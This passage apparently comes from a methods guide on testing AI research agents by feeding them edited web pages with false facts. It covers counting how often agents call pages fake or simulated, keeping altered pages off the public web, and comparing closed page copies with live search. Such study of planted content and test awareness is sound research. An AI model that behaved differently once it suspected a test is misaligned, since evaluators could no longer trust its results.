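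The agent's reasoning during the test is more direct evidence of suspicion. The experimenter can count how often the agent calls a page fake or simulated in the original runs and in the edited ones. Equal rates suggest that the closed copy or the topic caused the suspicion, while a higher rate in the edited runs suggests that the edits did. The main result should include all runs, because removing those in which the agent was suspicious from only one group would distort the comparison.

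### Keeping false pages off the public web

An altered page on the public web can mislead people outside the experiment. A false founding year might do little harm, but a false drug dosage could injure someone. Search engines, archives and AI companies may also copy the page before the experimenter takes it down. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* kept its false documents in isolated collections for this reason. Rousseau and colleagues generated 809,205 documents without intending to distribute them, and they promise to attach a warning to any samples they publish.

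A closed copy also makes for a better experiment. On the public web, a page can show only one version at a time, and the experimenter can't control when search engines update their copies. Other websites may repeat the false value, which would contaminate the runs meant to use the original.

A saved collection of pages is less realistic than the live web. An agent will sometimes request a page that nobody saved, and if many of these requests fail, it has fewer sources to compare with the edited page, which could raise the adoption rate. Collecting pages from many preliminary runs reduces this problem, and the results should include the share of requests that failed. A saved collection also becomes outdated, and its search engine will rank pages differently from a commercial one. Generated pages are even less realistic because, as Rousseau and colleagues point out, they may be cleaner and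 less varied than real search results.

Editing live results before they reach the agent, as Yang and colleagues did, lets a test use a real search engine without changing the public pages. But other researchers would need the stored results to repeat the test exactly, and copyright may prevent their publication. Yang and colleagues plan to release only the pages' addresses.

An experimenter can estimate how much realism a closed copy loses by running the agent on unedited pages both in the copy and on the live web. If the agent makes about as many searches, cites similar kinds of sources and gives the same founding year in both, the copy is probably a fair substitute. Experimenters can also run this comparison on commercial products that let developers replace the search tool.
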